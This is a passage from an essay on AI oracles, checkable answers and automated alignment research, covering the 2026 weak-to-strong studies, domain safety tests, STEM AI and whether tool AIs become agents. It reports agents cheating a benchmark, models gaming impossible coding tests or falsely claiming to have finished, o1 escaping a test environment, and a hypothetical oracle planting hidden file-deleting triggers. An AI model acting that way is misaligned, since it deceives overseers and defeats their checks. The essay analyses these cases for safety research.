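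When people can't judge a piece of work directly, they can look at how it was produced. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob couldn't have invented a story that good. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a sixty-page argument from an oracle becomes weaker evidence for its conclusion as the oracle gets better at writing convincing arguments, so people have to rely more on evidence about how the developers trained the oracle.

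Carlsmith hopes to automate the experimental work first and use it to improve everything else. Thousands of AI researchers could test forms of debate, study how systems generalise from easy questions to hard ones, and look inside models for signs of deception. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* replies that normal science depends on conceptual work more than he allows. The commenter had looked up how long certain brain chemicals take to be reabsorbed after release, and found that the published figures differed widely. More measurements won't help much until someone works out what each experiment measured.

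Two studies from 2026 show how well the automation works when there is a number to improve. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem in which a weak model supervises a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the gap that the training closes:

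(trained model − weak teacher) ÷ (best possible − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model could reach 80 percent, a score of 0.97 means the strong model reaches 79.4 percent. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and scored 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

One of their methods, which scored 0.93, is a small step towards eliciting latent knowledge. Without labels, it searched inside the strong model for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones, and gave more weight to the teacher's answers that agreed with this pattern.

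Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on mathematics, scoring 0.94, and less well on code, scoring 0.47. One of the agents' ideas brought no significant improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct and told the strong model to ignore its teacher. The researchers could still follow what the agents were doing, so they caught this and disqualified it.

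Chen and colleagues extended the work to ten faults, including deception and flattery. Against 28 experienced researchers, who had proposed ideas for seven of the faults, the agents' best method won on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, since each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing it fail, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its score in an automated audit to 65 percent, close to the 72 percent of the version Anthropic released.

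Both teams say that their results may not extend to questions without a clear measure. Somebody still has to decide whether a model that scores 72 percent in an audit will behave well when it has real power. That is conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, and Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems doing it to make mistakes that people find especially hard to catch. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some mistakes would also be unlikely for a person to make, so reviewers would not look for them. In their example, an AI system doing research names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

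Today's models make cruder mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of samples. People can catch these mistakes because they know the tasks were impossible.

An oracle without goals would presumably cheat less, but it could still overlook a mistaken assumption shared by ten reassuring studies. In most sciences, someone would later find and correct the mistake, but an AI company that relies on a mistaken safety assessment may release a dangerous system first. Companies may also use each generation of AI to help assess the next, so a dangerous system that wrongly passed would help assess its successor. If each of five assessments had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous system, the chance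 of at least one such mistake would be about 23 percent.

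## In which domains the system can safely be used

An AI company that trusts a mistaken safety assessment may release a dangerous system, but a mathematician who asks for a proof of a fixed statement risks very little. Whether an oracle is safe to use therefore depends heavily on what people ask it about. Four tests help to sort the domains:

1. Is there a check that shows whether the answer is right?
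2. Does the check cover everything that matters?
3. Can people make the check before the answer does harm?
4. Is a correct answer itself dangerous?

A better verifier helps with the first three tests, which concern wrong or incomplete answers. It doesn't help when a correct answer is dangerous, and may increase the danger, because a poison recipe is more useful to a murderer once someone has confirmed that it works.

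### Eight domains

| Domain | Is there a check? | Does it cover what matters? | Before harm is done? | Dangerous if correct? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | Yes, a proof checker | Yes, if people have checked the statement | Yes | Rarely | Safe, because people rely only on the theorem, which the check covers |
| Algorithms | Yes, a proof or a timed run | Nearly, if the task is fully specified | Yes, on an isolated machine | Sometimes, as in codebreaking | Safe, except where the algorithm itself would help attackers |
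| Software | Yes, tests and proofs | Only with a full specification | Mostly | Sometimes, as with attack tools | Safe for small, fully specified parts, because tests miss what nobody thought of |
| Materials | Yes, make it and measure it | No, it leaves out ageing and toxicity | Usually, with small samples | Sometimes, as with explosives | Safe in a careful laboratory, but wider use needs further tests |
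| Drugs | Yes, but slowly | No, it misses rare and late effects | Only partly, since the last test is on patients | Sometimes, as with poisons | Usable within clinical trials, which limit how many people a bad drug can hurt |
| Pathogen biology | Often | No | Not always, since the experiment may be the danger | Often | Unsafe for open use, because a true answer may help an attacker |
| Economic policy | Rarely a clear one | No | No | Seldom | Suitable for advice only, because people live with a policy before anyone can judge it |
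| AI design | Yes for ability, only partly for safety | No | Not for powerful systems | Often | Least safe, because it does badly on all four tests |

Drugs are a fairly safe domain even though they fail two of the tests. Medicine has long dealt with compounds that nobody can fully trust, so doctors start with low doses and a few volunteers, and stop the trial if people fall ill. This limits the harm but doesn't rule it out. Economic policy has no equivalent trial, because a country can't run the same decade both with and without a tax. An oracle could still find an error in a budget or a gap in an economist's argument, which people can check for themselves.

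In AI design, even a correct answer is dangerous if it shows how to build a system that nobody can control.

The verdicts apply to typical questions, and individual questions can be exceptions. Splitting a number into its prime factors is pure mathematics, and one multiplication checks the answer, but if the number protects a bank's messages, the answer lets a thief read them. Whether an approved antibiotic kills a common bacterium is a question about pathogens, but the answer is nearly always harmless. People who run an oracle would therefore do better to judge each question than to approve whole fields, although a rule about fields is easier to enforce.

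### What a check leaves out

A check tests only the property someone asked about. If a million molecules bind tightly enough to the chemist's protein and a tenth of them damage the liver, the harmful ones will still pass her binding test.

If the oracle's choice is unrelated to liver damage, her risk of getting a molecule that harms the liver is 10 percent. If it picks the tightest binders, the risk may be higher, say 40 percent, because a molecule that binds tightly to one protein may bind to others too. If the oracle is hostile, the risk is 100 percent. The binding test gives the same result in all three cases.

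She now adds a liver test that catches nine damaging molecules out of ten and never rejects a harmless one:

| How the oracle chose the molecule | Risk before the liver test | Risk if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Without regard to the liver | 10% | 1.1% |
| By how tightly it binds | 40% | 6.3% |
| In order to do harm | 100% | 100% |

The last row doesn't improve because 10,000 of the 100,000 damaging molecules pass the liver test, and a hostile oracle that can predict the test will choose one of them. More tests make accidents rare, but they protect much less against an oracle that selects the damaging molecules they miss. LawZero's argument that a predictor without goals is unlikely to make coordinated errors therefore matters far more to a chemist than to a mathematician with a proof checker.

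Accidents can also be serious. The chemists who introduced CFCs as refrigerants around 1930 wanted a substance that wouldn't burn or poison people, and CFCs met both requirements. Scientists realised only in the 1970s that these gases damage the ozone layer, so nobody had hidden the danger from the chemists.

A hostile oracle has even more ways to cause harm when its answer is a program. Suppose the chemist's slide-measuring program works perfectly unless the file name contains one particular eight-letter string, in which case it deletes her records. There are about 209 billion such strings, so a billion random tests would have less than a 0.5 percent chance of triggering the deletion. A formal proof can rule this out, but only if it covers everything the program does, including what it does to other files. Even then, a program can leak a secret through its running time if the specification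 doesn't mention time.

The risk disappears when the answer has no properties that matter beyond those requested. For example, a set of whole numbers whose differences cover a range has no side effects. It also helps if only one answer is correct, as with the prime factors of a number, because the oracle then has nothing to choose between. Choosing one of a million binding molecules gives an oracle about 20 bits of freedom, and writing a thousand-line program gives it far more.

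A long proof also leaves the system much freedom, since the same theorem can have many proofs. This is harmless as long as people use only the theorem. But mathematicians who study the proof for ideas, or engineers who copy a construction from it, rely on more than the checker confirmed.

Sarma and Hay don't consider flaws in algebra programs inherently risky while people use the programs only for algebra, but they fear that a more general system might exploit the flaws.

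### Correct answers that are dangerous

Restricting an oracle to one field does little to keep dangerous knowledge from attackers, because an oracle that knows only about pathogens would still know what an attacker might ask about. Bengio and colleagues suggest narrowing what an AI knows, limiting its actions, and limiting how far ahead it can plan, but as ways to make an agent less able to escape control.

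Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* (2025), he writes that a rich person with bad intentions could already try to hire chemists to make a weapon, but would have trouble finding a willing team. A capable AI system could offer similar skill to far more people without refusing. Aguirre thinks that improved versions of current safeguards may be enough if developers control access to the system. If they publish it for anyone to modify, users can probably remove the safeguards, so he wants strong limits on what developers may release.

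Controlled access allows defences that depend on a user's history. Suppose an oracle has a million users, ten of whom want to do serious harm, and its guardrail blocks 99 percent of dangerous questions. If each of the ten tries 50 wordings, and the guardrail's failures are independent, the chance that any one of them gets an answer is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39 percent

About four of the ten would succeed. If the operators closed each account after three blocked questions, the chance would fall to about 3 percent, and most likely none of the ten would succeed. But the ten could open new accounts, and the rule would also lock out some honest researchers who study dangerous diseases in order to treat them.

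### An oracle that only reports whether a proof exists

The most severe restriction comes from Yudkowsky, in a dialogue between two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and she tightens the design each time Bob finds a way it could do harm. She puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, and Bob points out that it can still manipulate whoever reads the answers. She then limits the answers to a few bits and asks only which of two policies is better. Bob replies that a hostile AI could use even that answer to steer people towards a worse future.

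Her final version deals only with statements that people have written down in advance in set theory:

1. The AI searches for a proof of the statement.
2. A separate program checks the proof and prints 1 if it is valid and 0 otherwise.
3. The operators read that one digit and destroy everything else with thermite.

Like a low-bandwidth oracle, this system can choose only from a fixed list of answers, but it can't produce a false 1 unless the checker is faulty. It can produce a misleading 0 by withholding a proof, so a 0 means only that the checker received no valid proof. A hostile system could still send up to 1,000 bits by choosing which of 1,000 theorems to prove, though people would at least know that everything it confirmed was true.

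Bob accepts that this might work, but he thinks it would be useless for protecting the world from dangerous AI. When Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, Bob answers that the machine could advance some areas of mathematics by decades, but would advance his own field, the theory of safe AI, by perhaps a week or a month, because most of the work there is finding the right theorem to prove. If the AI suggested the theorems as well, it would again have a lot of freedom to influence how people design AI.

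Aaronson raises a similar puzzle about an oracle that can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Such an oracle could also tell whether a mathematical statement has a proof, since someone can write a program that goes through every possible proof and stops if it finds one that works. He asks which program would be most useful to ask about, and whether the answer could help cure cancer or deal with global warming. *A list of things I might do with a proof oracle*, a post on LessWrong, suggests many uses, including finding a profitable way to trade shares. A commenter objected that many of them are hard to write as formal statements. Share trading is one example, since no theorem guarantees that future prices will behave like past ones.

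Bob's verdict seems right about the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians now have the proof, but it's hard to see how it makes AI safer. He is too pessimistic about software, though. "No input of up to 64 megabytes makes this program crash" is a precise statement that people can write in advance, and a reliable 1 would be useful to everyone who runs the program, even if nobody saw the proof. The drawback of the restriction is that the oracle can't suggest a better program when the answer is 0.

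### Leaving people out of the training

Evan Hubinger proposed a looser restriction in 2020, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't reasoning about anything else. A model that has learned little about people should be much worse at deceiving them.

The idea builds on *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019), which argues that AI safety researchers should do more work on systems that don't model people's thinking or preferences. Its main example is an AI that designs a transport system for a new city. People inspect the design and find it convincing. But if the AI has learned what people approve of, it may have made the design look good instead of making it good, so their inspection is a less independent check.

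A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and 90 percent of good designs look good to the inspectors. If the AI knows nothing about the inspectors, perhaps 10 percent of bad designs also look good, and a design that passes is good with probability

0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05) = 90 percent

If the AI has learned to please inspectors, 60 percent of its bad designs might look good. The probability then falls to

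0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) = 60 percent

Kumar and Garrabrant accept that leaving out human models doesn't fully remove the problem. If developers keep rejecting designs that look wrong and adjusting the AI, they will gradually favour versions whose flaws they can't see. This effect is weaker because it occurs only when people inspect something. They also worry about programming errors. A faulty system that knows nothing about people might waste time on puzzles, whereas one that understands people might manipulate them or, if a sign in its objective were reversed, pursue the opposite of what they want.

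The restriction has several drawbacks. A system that doesn't understand people can't work out what they mean, so its users have to specify everything exactly. The restriction is also hard to enforce, because a transport system is designed for human passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever wrote it. A system that learns from human corrections also learns about the people who make them. And human reasoning may be the best available model for some tasks. Claude learned from human writing, and a company that gave up such text might fall well behind even in mathematics, where leaving it out seems easiest.

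Hubinger noted that STEM AI can't help much with making other AI systems safe, because that requires thinking about people. It could therefore speed up dangerous technology without speeding up the work needed to control it. He also thought a very capable version might still develop dangerous aims or build another model that does reason about the outside world.

STEM AI would also be hard to combine with a guardrail like LawZero's. To predict whether an answer will lead to harm, a guardrail has to predict what the reader will do with it. A system trained only on chemistry can estimate how poisonous a compound is, but not whether the person asking wants to poison someone. Developers would need people, or a separate system that models people, to decide which answers to release.

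Oracles for mathematics and materials science could lose relatively little if developers left out knowledge about people. A drug oracle would need to know about human bodies but much less about human minds. Answering economic policy questions requires a model of how people behave, so the restriction would exclude that domain, which already does badly on the first three tests.

### Whether checkable answers could be enough

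If people restrict an oracle to answers they can check, they give up some of what it could do. Yudkowsky thinks they would give up everything that could avert a catastrophe. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (first published in 2022), he considers a "pivotal act", roughly a single action large enough to end the danger from other AI systems. If people can't already carry out such an act, the AI must know something they don't, so they can't use their own knowledge to predict everything its plan will do. He concludes that "There is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable", where AGI means an AI with abilities at least as general as a person's.

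His analogy is an air conditioner shown to someone in the thirteenth century. Even with the full design, they wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they don't know. They could easily run it and feel the air, but they couldn't tell what the gas inside might do if it leaked.

Christiano replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, rejecting the idea that any single act has to be pivotal. He argues that AI systems could help with safety research, show convincingly how dangerous other systems are, and take up opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise use to grow. He also calls the claim about checking probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because he thinks that "in virtually every domain" of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. But he agrees that powerful AI could permanently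 disempower humanity, and that companies may be able to build valuable products without first solving the problem.

If the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent a year, the chance over ten years is 65 percent. If many modest advances together halve the annual risk, the ten-year risk falls to 40 percent, and halving the annual risk again lowers the ten-year risk to 22 percent. But even at 2.5 percent a year, the risk over a century is 92 percent. Yudkowsky is right that the annual risk eventually has to fall close to zero, but it could do so through many steps rather than one decisive act.

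An answer can be far beyond people and still be checkable if they need only the theorem. No human could follow 17 million lines of proof, yet a program checked them in minutes. MIRI's essay therefore goes too far in saying that an AI whose actions people can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than humans in that domain. But checking an answer is not always faster than finding it, since researchers took much longer to check Claude's attack on the weakened AES cipher than Claude took to find it.

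Christiano's hope is most plausible for advances like proofs that widely used software has no exploitable crashes. Such proofs would make it harder for a hostile AI to break into computers, and people can check them without trusting the AI that wrote them. The hope is much less plausible for a proposed design of a safe superintelligence, because people can't yet state the properties that matter most. A checkable advance lowers the overall risk only if it doesn't help careless developers build dangerous systems faster.

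### Competition from agents

This may matter little if nobody wants an oracle. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tool AIs because they are both more useful and more intelligent. In this debate, a "tool AI" gives people information and leaves the actions to them, as a map application suggests a route but doesn't drive the car.

Part of the argument is that human review limits a system's speed. If a person's review takes up half the time of each decision in a trading system, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the system's speed. As the AI improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay, so the company has more reason to remove them. Gwern adds that people may not be much of a safeguard by then. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, the humans at first contributed good moves, but from around 2007 their mistakes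 increasingly decided games.

This pressure varies by domain. If a mouse experiment takes eight weeks and the chemist spends two days deciding what to do next, removing her saves about 3 percent of the time. If a programmer spends an hour reading code that takes a minute to test, removing him makes the cycle about 60 times as fast. Competition should therefore push people out of drug research more slowly than out of software. The pressure should also be strong in AI design, where many experiments finish within hours and safety checks are poor.

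Gwern also argues that acting makes a system better at learning. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. For example, a trial that adapts to its early results can often stop much sooner than one with a fixed size. An agent can also behave like a tool whenever acting doesn't help, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

That last step is valid as a comparison of performance, but it leaves out the damage an agent might do. It also doesn't show that the part of the system with the knowledge must have goals, since a predictor and some ordinary code can choose experiments without having goals. Large models trained only to predict fixed data may supply most of the intelligence, with a smaller agent built around them. This answers the argument about learning better than the one about money, because the combined system is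 still an agent if nobody approves its choices.

A tool may even advise its user to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* considers an AI that someone asks for the best plan within their resources. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. If the chemist asked how to finish her research sooner, the oracle might sensibly advise her to connect it to her laboratory.

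Companies already have commercial reasons to do this. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI laboratories are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it. It also argues that training AIs to solve harder problems tends to make them act like agents anyway, and gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

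Aguirre proposes limiting the competition by law. He would allow systems that are autonomous, general or highly capable, with more care for those that combine two of these properties, but would prohibit systems that fully combine all three. This would permit capable general oracles that take no actions, and specialised systems such as those that predict the results of experiments. He wants developers of systems that act by themselves to state how likely the systems are to fail and to justify the figure. Future of Life Institute's *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements with Anthony Aguirre*, a later podcast, adds legal liability and international cooperation to the plan.

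He admits that cures would take longer to arrive and calls this "a real cost". The delay would probably be smaller for drugs than for many other products, because an agent can't make a year-long trial finish in a month. He also argues that people can build more powerful systems later, once they know how to do it safely, but may not be able to undo a disaster. This is a good reason for the world as a whole to wait, but a much weaker one for a single company, since a rival may take its customers in the meantime. The plan therefore depends on governments enforcing the same limits on everyone.

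LawZero is less restrictive. It expects Scientist AI to help researchers in fields such as medicine, climate science and cybersecurity, and to act as a guardrail that checks what other companies' agents do. A company could then buy the predictor and keep its agent, so the predictor wouldn't have to do the agent's work better than the agent does. But LawZero also plans to build its own agents, which its theorem doesn't cover.
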